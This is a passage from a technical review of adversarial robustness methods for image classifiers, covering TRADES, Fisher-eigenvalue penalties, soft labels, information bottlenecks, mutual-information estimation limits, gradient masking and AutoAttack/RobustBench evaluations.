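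A large λ has the same effect as a budget that is too large. In the earlier example with points at 0, 2 and 4, the ideal robust classifier is certain at the three original points and uncertain at 1 and 3. Its clean loss is zero and its KL term is 0.918 bits. A classifier that always gives each class a probability of one third has a clean loss of 1.585 bits and a KL term of zero. With λ = 1, the ideal classifier has the lower total loss, at 0.918 bits compared with 1.585. With λ = 2, its total rises to 1.837 bits, so the classifier that ignores its input would have the lower TRADES loss.

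This may help explain a result that surprised Bhagoji and colleagues. Earlier work had found TRADES more robust than standard adversarial training at small budgets. At the large budgets where images begin to conflict, they found TRADES less robust on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, in both cross-entropy and error rate.

On CIFAR-10, with two classes and a budget of 1, TRADES failed on new images in the same way as the adversarial training described earlier. Both methods had a loss of around 1 nat (1.44 bits), more than the 1 bit that a classifier would get by always giving each class a probability of 50%. The networks classified slightly more than half of the images correctly, so they must have been very confident in many of their wrong predictions. At a budget of 2, the accuracy of both methods on new images fell below 50%.

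In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues still described adversarial training, with the improvements in TRADES, as the most successful approach. Most of the later gains they list come from other parts of training, including larger networks, more data, early stopping, smoother activation functions and averaging the weights over the course of training. Wei and colleagues compare several newer methods that do change the attack or the loss.

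### Penalising the leading Fisher eigenvalue

TRADES has to search for a bad perturbation at every training step. Shen and colleagues wanted to avoid the search by penalising sensitivity directly. Since the largest small change in the output is about ½λ_max ε², they started from

ordinary loss + μ λ_max(F),

where μ is the weight of the penalty and F is the input Fisher matrix. They then made two substitutions to simplify the calculation. First, they replaced F with a smaller matrix that describes how the log-probabilities change with the network's output probabilities p₁, …, p_K, instead of with the pixels. Second, they replaced the largest eigenvalue with the sum of all eigenvalues, which is never smaller. The penalty that remains is

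μ (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_K).

This takes almost no computation, but it no longer measures sensitivity. The full matrix is F = J′GJ, where G is the smaller matrix and J contains the rates at which the output probabilities change with the pixels. The first substitution drops J, so a network whose output changes sharply after a tiny change in the image gets the same penalty as a stable network with the same output.

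For the logistic model with weights of length 4, the final penalty even moves in the opposite direction from the eigenvalue.

| Confidence | True λ_max | Substitute, 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.44 | 11.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.016 | 1,001 |

In practice, the method penalises confidence. With ten classes and μ = 0.02, a value Shen and colleagues used on MNIST, the total is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of only about 31% and each of the others 7.7%, even if the image is unmistakable. This is close to label smoothing, an older technique that replaces a label of 100% with a lower percentage. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but consider their version better explained because they derived it mathematically, although the derivation fails at the first substitution.

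The penalty barely affected clean accuracy on MNIST, which was 98.8% at μ = 0.022. At this setting, one-step spectral attacks of length 6 fooled the network on fewer than 10% of images. A length of 6 is about twice that at which training images of 3s and 7s begin to conflict, so the low rate is probably due more to a weak attack than to a robust network. Three other one-step attacks of the same length fooled a network trained with μ = 0.02 on more than 60% of images.

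Tests with nine standard attacks showed more modest gains, though all nine needed larger perturbations against the penalised network. For projected gradient descent with random starts, the average perturbation limit per pixel rose from 0.073 to 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shen and colleagues also tested the penalised network on adversarial images made for the ordinary one, and it classified 92% to 99% of them correctly. They point out that most of these images had been changed only just enough to fool the ordinary network, so even a slightly different network may classify them correctly.

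### Labels from the optimal classifier

Adversarial training normally sets the target probability of the correct label to 100%, however the attacker changes the image. When the attack budget is large, these targets contradict each other. If an attacker can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse into the same image, training pushes the network to answer "cat" with certainty in one step and "horse" in another.

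Bhagoji and colleagues replaced these hard labels with soft ones from the optimal classifier. Their calculation on the conflict graph gives each training image v a value q_v, the lowest probability that the optimal classifier assigns to the image's correct label anywhere within the attacker's reach. In the earlier four-point example, the class A point at 0 has q = 1/3 and the two class B points near it have q = 2/3. All three points therefore get the same soft label, one third A and two thirds B, so the network has the same training target wherever the attacker can move an A point and a B point to the same input.

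The drawback of soft labels is that they can favor the wrong class for a clean point. In the same example, the A point's label gives B a higher probability than A. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore clip the labels by setting a minimum probability for the correct class. If the minimum were 0.5, the probability of A in the A point's label would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and the B labels would stay at 2/3. Clipping brings back a little of the contradiction, but the network no longer learns that the A point is probably a B.

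They tested the method on two classes of Fashion-MNIST with a ResNet-18. The caption of their results table calls the figures accuracies, but they are losses, so lower is better. Here they are in bits:

| | Training loss, budget 4.6 | Test loss, budget 4.6 | Training loss, budget 5.0 | Test loss, budget 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Clipped soft labels | 0.470 | 0.478 | 0.604 | 0.606 |
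| Optimum for the training images | 0.440 | – | 0.579 | – |

Measured in nats, the test loss fell from 0.348 to 0.331 at the smaller budget and from 0.451 to 0.420 at the larger one. On the training images, the soft labels closed about half of the gap to the optimum at budget 4.6 and nearly two thirds at 5.0. They also lowered the error rate on the MNIST datasets for a range of budgets.

These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. At budget 5.0, the attack understated the loss of the ResNet-50 mentioned earlier by at least 0.020 bits. The soft labels lowered the test loss by 0.025 to 0.045 bits, and some of that drop could be because the attack happened to work less well on the new network.

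The classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss on hard labels is already the ideal robust classifier, with the same q values, so soft labels only help a network find it. Where images don't conflict, every q_v is 1 and the soft labels are identical to the hard ones. The method therefore can't improve training at the usual image budgets, where trained networks are furthest from the bound.

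### Features that stay informative under attack

A classifier usually consists of a part g that turns the image into a list of features and a simpler part that chooses a label from them. If an attack removes the information from the features, nothing in the second part can restore it. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, therefore define the vulnerability of the features as

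V(g) = I(X; g(X)) − min over attacks of I(Y; g(Y)),

where Y = X + E is the attacked data and the attacker has a per-input budget. The first term is the information that the features contain about the clean image, and the second is the information that attacked features contain about the attacked image.

They then bound the error rate. A classifier that sees only g(Y) can't have more information about the label than the features have about the attacked image, so Fano's inequality applies. With M equally common labels, the worst-case error rate of any classifier built on g is at least

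1 − [min I(Y; g(Y)) + 1] / log₂ M.

With ten classes and a worst-case information of 1 bit, every classifier built on these features has an error rate of at least 39.8% under attack. The bound is never above zero for two classes, so it doesn't constrain the error rate in that case.

For that case, Zhu and colleagues prove a separate theorem about two Gaussian classes and a single yes-or-no feature. It relates V to the adversarial gap G, which is the rise in the best classifier's error rate under attack. The published inequality has its two ends the wrong way round. It should be

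1 − h(½ − G/2) ≤ V ≤ 1 − h(½ − G),

where h is the binary entropy. A gap of 20 percentage points corresponds to a vulnerability of only 0.03 to 0.12 bits, so a small loss of information can go with a large loss of accuracy.

The training method rewards I(X; g(X)) and penalises V(g). If both terms have the same weight, this maximises the worst-case information. Neither term uses labels, so the method can learn from unlabelled images. But the features may then preserve something useless for the task, such as background brightness.

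Low vulnerability doesn't guarantee robustness either. Suppose a yes-or-no feature gives "yes" for 90 of 100 images, and the attacker can change only five of these to "no". Each change splits the answers more evenly and raises their entropy, so the vulnerability is zero. A classifier that relies on the feature still gets five more images wrong. High worst-case information is necessary for a robust classifier, as the bound shows, but not sufficient.

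In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that networks with less vulnerable features were also more robust classifiers. Features trained with their method also did better in later classification tasks. They compare their method with earlier work by Pensia and colleagues, who measured the robustness of features by Fisher information, which describes only very small perturbations. V accounts for the attacker's full budget.

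### Information bottlenecks

An information bottleneck starts from nearly the opposite aim. It looks for features Z that maximise

I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z),

so it keeps information about the label and discards other information about the image. The weight β sets how much it discards. The hope is that an attacker has less to exploit once the network has forgotten irrelevant detail.

But the objective uses only clean data, so it doesn't distinguish robust features from fragile ones that carry the same information, such as the average and the first copy in the earlier hundred-copy example. The worst-case information of Zhu and colleagues does distinguish them. Against an attack of length 1, it is zero for the first copy and one bit for whether the average is above 0.5.

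Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, argue that the random noise in earlier bottleneck methods limits their robustness, and propose a version without it. A second network T looks at pairs of images and features and learns to give high scores to genuine pairs and low scores to mismatched ones. The better it can do this, the more information the features contain about the images:

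I(X;Z) = max over T of 𝔼[T(X,Z)] − ln 𝔼[e^T(X̃,Z)],

where X̃ is a randomly chosen image unrelated to Z and the result is in nats. Training alternates between improving T for a few steps and changing the main network to make its features harder to match with their images while still predicting the label. To save time, T receives only the pixels that affect the features most. This contest between two networks is the reason for the word "adversarial" in the name, and the training uses no attacked images.

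Without noise, features that vary continuously with the image generally contain infinite information about it. The penalty therefore depends on how well a particular network T can match images and features, and the plotted amounts of information depend on how they were estimated.

Zhai and Zhang compared their method with an ordinary network, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and two noisy bottlenecks, VIB and NIB. One test used the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 0.05 per pixel, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The other used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

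| Method | MNIST, accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | CIFAR-10, accuracy | MNIST, DeepFool length | Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool length | CIFAR-10, DeepFool length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.5% | 39.3% | 25.1% | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 63.8% | 62.3% | 46.5% | 1.86 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| VIB | 45.4% | 45.2% | 38.7% | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| NIB | 72.1% | 47.5% | 36.6% | 1.26 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
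| Adversarial bottleneck | 89.5% | 63.5% | 41.8% | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1.40 |

The new method did best in most of the paper's tests, but dropout was better on CIFAR-10 at this limit and on Fashion-MNIST at 0.15. The new method's advantage also shrank on harder images. At a limit of 0.15, it classified only 12% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

As β falls, I(U;Z) and I(X;Z) at first rise together, and then I(U;Z) levels off while I(X;Z) keeps rising. Zhai and Zhang found that, on MNIST, the network was most robust at the β where I(U;Z) begins to level off. This gives a way to choose β without running an attack, but the evidence comes from one-step attacks, which are much easier to withstand than the multi-step attacks that Mądry and colleagues had used four years earlier. The paper also doesn't compare the bottleneck with adversarial training.

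### Structured confidence perturbation

Wei and colleagues use the two attacks from the previous section for adversarial training. With structured confidence perturbation, they add an attacked copy of each image in a batch and keep its correct label. The attack shifts every pixel value by 8 on the 0–255 scale, in the direction given by the signs of the leading Fisher eigenvector. The network then takes one ordinary training step on the clean and attacked images, weighted equally. Training with single point perturbation differs only in the attack, which takes several smaller steps. As printed, its algorithm never brings the image back within the allowed perturbation size, so the perturbations could be larger than intended with enough steps.

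Wei and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). They tested it with AutoAttack (a standard combination of attacks that need no tuning) at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and with a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack. Each cell in the following table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for clean images, then under the Carlini–Wagner attack, then under AutoAttack.

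| Training attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 78.9 / 46.2 / 62.4 | 77.7 / 50.3 / 64.2 | 75.4 / 48.3 / 62.5 |
| TRADES | 80.7 / 48.7 / 64.9 | 82.5 / 49.2 / 67.3 | 80.2 / 50.1 / 64.7 |
| MIFGSM | 81.9 / 51.0 / 64.1 | 81.4 / 53.3 / 65.1 | 78.9 / 49.4 / 61.8 |
| NIFGSM | 81.3 / 52.1 / 65.1 | 82.6 / 52.3 / 67.4 | 81.3 / 54.9 / 67.1 |
| DIFGSM | 81.5 / 50.2 / 64.2 | 80.8 / 53.3 / 67.0 | 79.6 / 52.5 / 66.0 |
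| Jitter | 78.0 / 50.0 / 64.9 | 80.1 / 50.5 / 65.8 | 72.1 / 47.0 / 60.4 |
| PIFGSM | 82.6 / 48.4 / 64.2 | 82.5 / 52.3 / 67.0 | 80.4 / 52.7 / 67.8 |
| VNIFGSM | 76.1 / 47.5 / 59.3 | 74.5 / 46.9 / 59.3 | 62.2 / 41.3 / 49.2 |
| Single point perturbation | 81.9 / 60.3 / 70.2 | 82.5 / 60.8 / 70.7 | 83.1 / 61.1 / 71.0 |
| Structured confidence perturbation | 82.7 / 55.3 / 70.5 | 83.2 / 55.5 / 71.5 | 83.2 / 59.0 / 72.5 |

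The five methods ending in "FGSM" are variants of the fast gradient sign method. The two new methods beat every other method under both attacks, usually by several points. Against AutoAttack on ResNet-18, they differ from each other by only 0.3 points, less than the sampling error for 10,000 test images.

The test attacks are smaller than the training attacks. An image in which every colour value moves by 8 steps is 1.74 from the original, about three and a half times the AutoAttack budget of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by 2.3 steps. The results therefore don't show how well the networks would do if an attacker could change every value by 8 steps.

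It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the KL divergence. Wei and colleagues present single point perturbation as a combination of two simpler attacks, cross-entropy alone (62.4% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18) and KL divergence alone (64.9%). The combination reaches 70.2%. But the "KL alone" result is TRADES, which also has a different training loss. In another experiment, they weighted the KL term at 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and accuracy changed only mildly. At a weight of 0.1, the attack is mostly an ordinary cross-entropy attack, so if it does almost as well as the full version, most of the gain over projected gradient descent probably comes from something else in the training procedure.

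Wei and colleagues also compared their ResNet-18 results with those of six recent training methods. One of these, AR-AT from 2025, also encourages a network to respond in the same way to clean and attacked images. GAWP, a 2024 method that perturbs the network's weights during training, was the most accurate of the six under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 70.5% for structured confidence perturbation. But GAWP was more accurate on clean images, at 88.1% compared with 82.7%, so a user who expects few attacks would do better with GAWP.

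Results on datasets with more classes were less clear. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, structured confidence perturbation reached 32.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, single point perturbation 29.5%, and the best older method 28.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, single point perturbation did slightly better.

| Tiny-ImageNet (clean / Carlini–Wagner / AutoAttack, %) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
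|---|---|---|---|
| Single point perturbation | 34.4 / 24.1 / 24.3 | 34.4 / 23.5 / 23.8 | 34.5 / 24.8 / 24.9 |
| Structured confidence perturbation | 33.5 / 23.1 / 23.2 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 23.7 | 33.8 / 24.0 / 24.3 |

Wei and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified clean images that AutoAttack causes the model to misclassify. By this measure, structured confidence perturbation did better on ResNet-34, at 28.9% compared with 30.7%. But the model trained with it classified fewer images correctly both before and after the attack, so the lower rate comes from its lower accuracy on clean images.

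They suggest that many classes make the estimate of the Fisher matrix noisier, but their algorithm adds up the contributions of all classes exactly instead of estimating the matrix from a sample. Their other explanations are more plausible: the network fits this dataset poorly, and a single step is less reliable than several small ones. The method also takes much more computation, because it needs 200 gradients per image instead of ten. By the paper's formula, the remaining operations rise from about 300,000 per image on CIFAR-10 to about 500 million.

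A DenseNet-121 trained with structured confidence perturbation had 82.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, similar to the ResNets. All methods did much worse on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to the small dataset and partly to unstable gradients. The average size of the input gradient varied by 34.5% from batch to batch in the transformer, compared with 24.7% in ResNet-18 and 26.8% in DenseNet-121.

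The DenseNet was also tested on images that AutoAttack had made for other networks. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 94% to 95% correctly afterwards, compared with 91% to 93% for networks trained with older methods. Both ranges are high because the attacks transferred poorly to begin with.

Finally, Wei and colleagues checked whether training had reduced the leading Fisher eigenvalue. The median on CIFAR-10 was 0.029 for structured confidence perturbation, 0.113 for single point perturbation, 0.144 for projected gradient descent and 0.301 for TRADES. The new method therefore reduced the eigenvalue, as intended. But TRADES had about twice the median of projected gradient descent and was still more robust under both test attacks. Higher confidence alone can also make the eigenvalue smaller, so measuring it can't replace an attack as a test of robustness.

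## Checking that an attack is optimal and a defence is real

A formula for the optimal attack can be wrong, an estimate of information can be too low, and a defence can look strong because the test was weak. A reviewer can check for these errors in this order.

### A derived attack

The quickest test of a formula is to set the budget to zero. The attacker then can't change anything, so the formula should give the information in the clean data. Yi and colleagues' two-bit theorem fails this test because its conditions usually make the attacked reading independent of the label at every budget. A prediction that doesn't depend on the budget suggests that the derivation left out a constraint, in this case that each flip probability must lie between 0 and 1.

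The reviewer can then check signs and units. Mutual information is never negative, and it doesn't depend on whether a sensor reports in volts or millivolts. A formula that breaks either rule, like the one for attacks on a chosen subset of signals, probably uses differential entropy in place of mutual information. The true value may also be infinite, as when the reader receives a continuous signal without noise.

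The next check is a brute-force search on a small case. Yi and colleagues ran one that contradicted their theorem for two bits. Such searches soon become impossible as the case grows. With two labels and three data values, the attack has 12 free probabilities, and trying 100 values for each would mean 10²⁴ combinations. The search also has to include attacks that the formula rules out, or it can't show that the formula missed a better one.

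A classifier can show how close an attack is to optimal without a search for better attacks. By the minimax theorem, the uncertainty left by any attack is a lower limit on the optimum, h*, and the worst-case loss of any classifier is an upper limit. On the coin sensor with a budget of 0.1, the blind attack leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty. The classifier matched to it assigns a probability of 0.82 to the reported side, and no attack within the budget can raise its loss above 0.724 bits. The blind attack therefore falls short of the optimum by at most 0.044 bits. For the informed attack, both limits are 0.722 bits, which proves that it is optimal.

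### An estimated amount of information

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for photographs, so researchers often estimate it with a neural network T, like the second network in the adversarial bottleneck. T scores genuine pairs, such as an image and its own features, and mismatched pairs, and training tries to maximise

𝔼[T(genuine pair)] − ln 𝔼[e^T(mismatched pair)].

An estimator called MINE trains a network to estimate mutual information. If the averages it uses are exact, its estimate never exceeds the true value in nats, so a better network gives a tighter lower bound. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a network to pick the genuine partner from k candidates, and its estimate can't exceed ln k.

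With a finite sample, the exponential term can make the estimate much too high. Suppose T gives a score of F to all N genuine pairs in the sample and 0 to all N mismatched ones. The estimate is then F nats, however large F is. But other mismatched pairs, with a total probability of 1/N, may also score F. A sample of N pairs misses all of them at least a quarter of the time. If they exist, the average of e^T is at least e^F/N, so the formula's true value is at most ln N.

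McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no other estimator can avoid this problem. Let p be the distribution of genuine pairs, q that of mismatched ones, and m a mixture of the two with a share 1/N from p. The KL divergence of p from m is at most ln N, because m gives every pair at least 1/N of its probability under p. Yet at least a quarter of the time, a sample of N pairs from m contains none from p and looks just like a sample from q. An estimator whose lower bound holds with high confidence for every distribution must also be valid for m, so its bound almost never exceeds ln N, even if p is known exactly.

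For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ln N is 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits. McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit for the more common case where the estimator has only N genuine pairs and doesn't know p. At 99% confidence, this limit is 2 ln N + 5 nats, or 38.4 bits for 50,000 images. Doubling the number of images adds one bit to the first limit and two bits to the second.

Neither limit matters for the information about a label, because with ten classes I(U;Y) is at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, which ln N reaches with ten samples. The limits do matter for I(X;Z), the information that features contain about an image, which information bottlenecks penalise and Zhu and colleagues' method preserves. If an attack reduced I(X;Z) from 100 bits to 60, guaranteed lower bounds from 50,000 images could not exceed 38.4 bits before or after the attack, and might show no loss.

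An estimate can also be far off when the true value is well below the limit. McAllester and Stratos tested six lower-bound estimators on pairs of Gaussian variables with known mutual information. The estimators received the pairs in batches of 128, for which ln N is 7.0 bits. The table gives their final estimates, converted from nats to bits.

| True information (bits) | Six lower-bound estimators (bits) | Difference of entropies (bits) |
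|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 2.2 to 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 to 14.8 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 to 89.4 | 150.3 |

In the first row, all six estimators missed at least a third of the information, although the true value was below 7.0 bits. This bias remained even though the researchers had tuned every estimator to match the known answer as closely as possible. Some estimators, including MINE, also had high variance and sometimes gave wildly wrong values. Estimates above 7.0 bits don't contradict the theorem, because they come without a guarantee.

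The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's alternative. It fits one model to X and another to X given Y, and subtracts the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. The result can be too high or too low. On pairs of English and German sentences, it gave 54.7 bits. On shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, it gave −2.6 bits. An error of this size is small for sentences but would be most of the information in a ten-class label.

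The method is simpler for labels, because H(U) can be calculated from the class frequencies. Any classifier's cross-entropy loss on the attacked data is at least H(U|Y), so H(U) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(U;Y). If a classifier never gives any label a probability below 0.001, its average loss on 10,000 new images is within 0.16 bits of its true loss with 99% confidence. A reviewer can also shuffle the labels and repeat the training and the test. A clearly positive bound would then show that information about the test labels had leaked into training.

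A lower bound can prove that information survived an attack, but not that the attack removed any. If the estimate falls from 3 bits to 1, the attack may have removed information, or the estimator may have missed it. Zhu and colleagues' minimum error rate has the same problem. For ten classes, their formula gives a minimum of 39.8% if the features retain 1 bit under attack. If the features retain 3 bits but the estimator detects only 1, the true minimum from the formula is zero.

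### Gradient masking

A defence can make attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, but the gradient is of little use if the loss is flat or jagged around the image. This is called gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation.

Multiplying the earlier logistic model's weights and constant by 10 is enough to cause this. Its confidence p is then within 3 parts in 10 billion of 100%, which single precision rounds to 1, so a program that calculates the gradient from 1 − p gets exactly zero. The fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged, and the model seems perfectly robust, although its decision boundary hasn't moved.

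In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) found signs of masking in two noisy bottlenecks, VIB and the related CEB. Previous work had reported that CEB was more robust than adversarial training, with no loss of clean accuracy. In the 2021 tests on MNIST, a one-step attack could change each pixel by up to half of the full range. This budget is enough to turn every image the same grey, so no classifier should exceed the accuracy of guessing, about 10%. The VIB networks did, so the attack had missed successful perturbations. At a smaller budget of 0.2, a 40-step attack with enough random restarts reduced their accuracy to zero.

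On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks were more accurate under a standard 20-step attack than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had a reported accuracy of 45.8%. Under a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy fell to zero for the undefended networks and to 15.8% for the best CEB network. Results varied so much between training runs that Korshunova and colleagues could not tell whether bottlenecks help.

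They also tried VIB on a problem with two features. The sign of the first always gives the label, and an attacker usually needs a large change to flip it. The sign of the second matches the label 90% of the time and is easy to flip. The first feature contains all the information about the label, but VIB relied partly on the second, so an attack on the second alone could fool it.

Zhai and Zhang's adversarial bottleneck adds no noise, so these results don't show whether it masks gradients. Testing it with a one-step attack and DeepFool can't rule out masking either.

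Some researchers use a checklist to rule out masking. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists four checks for its defence, but two of them are the same comparison between a one-step and a 20-step attack. The other two test whether attackers who can see inside the network do more damage than those who can't, and whether unlimited perturbations reduce accuracy to chance or zero.

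A defence that fails one of these checks is probably masking gradients, but passing them all does not rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) shows this for Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network. The method passes a common five-point checklist even though its robustness comes mainly from masking. The noise changes each time a gradient is computed, so a single gradient can point in a poor direction. The paper recommends attacks that average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

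### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

The strongest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. If the defence adds noise, the tester averages over it. If a second system checks the label against the input, as in *Trust but Verify*, the tester searches for a perturbation that fools both. A paper that tests a new defence only with attacks designed for ordinary networks hasn't shown that the defence works.

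Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and their results depend on the tester's skill. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the standard alternative. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists its four parts:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with automatic step sizes.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a ratio of differences between the network's class scores. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change this ratio, so overconfidence can't hide the gradient.
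- FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.
- Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so if it succeeds where the other three fail, the defence is probably masking them.

An image counts towards a network's robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found that the reported robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points too high for most of them.

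RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has used AutoAttack since 2020. Late that year, the best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 65.87% when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Four proposed defences scored between 0% and 1.35%, little or no better than an undefended network. Two of these came from papers at major conferences. Mądry and colleagues' network still scored 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported.

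RobustBench limits the kinds of model it accepts instead of requiring adaptive attacks, on the grounds that a standard attack can then estimate robustness accurately. It also invites researchers to submit stronger attacks. A defence that relies on randomness or a separate detector still needs an adaptive test.

### One-step attacks and mismatched budgets

Resistance to a one-step Fisher attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the leading eigenvector may not point towards the nearest error, as the earlier three-class example showed. A network trained against a one-step attack can also resist that attack but fail against stronger ones, a problem called catastrophic overfitting.

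*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training with a one-step method, N-FGSM, and with ten-step projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under AutoAttack was similar when each colour value could change by up to 16 levels, at 10.3% for the one-step method and 10.9% for the ten-step method. When the limit was 32 levels, accuracy fell to 0% for the one-step method and 4.1% for the ten-step method. Structured confidence perturbation also trains on a one-step attack, so a reviewer should test it with a multi-step attack at the full perturbation limit used in training.

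The training and test budgets should use the same norm and size. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length well above 0.5, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets a single colour value change by 127 steps. Neither budget contains the other, so a result for one doesn't carry over. Small differences in size also matter, and RobustBench flags networks whose papers used 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

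A mismatch can also make the baseline too weak, as in Wei and colleagues' tests at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their projected gradient descent baseline had a robust accuracy of 62.4%, but in 2020 RobustBench already listed a ResNet-18 with 67.7% under the same test and 88.7% on clean images. Structured confidence perturbation is 2.8 points more accurate than that ResNet-18 under attack and 6.0 points less accurate on clean images.

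Even a well-matched test covers only one kind of attack. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 defended models. Under the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset and budget. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks, using only models for which Bunzel found a published result for the same architecture.

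| Dataset and budget | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 |

The figures date from July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the best result at 8/255 had risen by 9.4 points since late 2020. The losses in the last column are approximate because the ordinary networks' results come from papers and software collections with different training recipes.

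### What an optimal-loss bound adds

The best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 24.7% of test images at 8/255. The leaderboard doesn't show how much error is unavoidable, but the conflict graph gives bounds on it, at least for the training images. Since a change of 8 steps per colour value has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 can do everything the leaderboard's attacker can. Even against this stronger attacker, Dai and colleagues found a lower bound of zero for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and an upper bound close to zero. Some classifier can therefore get almost all the training images right under attack, so conflicts between these images can't explain the 24.7%.

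The lowest possible error rate may be higher on new images. If AutoAttack finds nearly all the successful perturbations, the leaderboard results imply that this rate is at most about 25% at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 13% at ℓ2 0.5. These upper limits are much lower than those from certified models, but a stronger attack could raise them.

When images do conflict, the bound separates the loss that better training might remove from the loss that no training can. For the ResNet-18 with hard labels in the earlier Fashion-MNIST test, better training could remove at most 0.072 of the 0.651 bits at a budget of 5. Without the bound, a developer might spend months trying to remove the rest.

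The bounds also help narrow down the causes of the remaining gap. Networks train on cross-entropy as a substitute for the error rate, but Bhagoji and colleagues found a gap in cross-entropy as well, so the substitution can't be the whole explanation. They also tried more than 15 activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, and none reduced the loss significantly.

The bound can also show that an attack is weak, as it did for the ResNet-50 whose measured loss fell below it. The grey-image check is the simplest version of this test, because the lowest possible error rate is obvious when an attack can make every image identical.

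The bound takes a lot of computation when there are many images, many classes or a large budget. For ten classes, Dai and colleagues also tried computing the two-class bound for each of the 45 pairs of classes and combining the results. This was the fastest of their methods and worked at larger budgets, but the bound was much looser. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the same shortcut would require bounds for almost 500,000 pairs.
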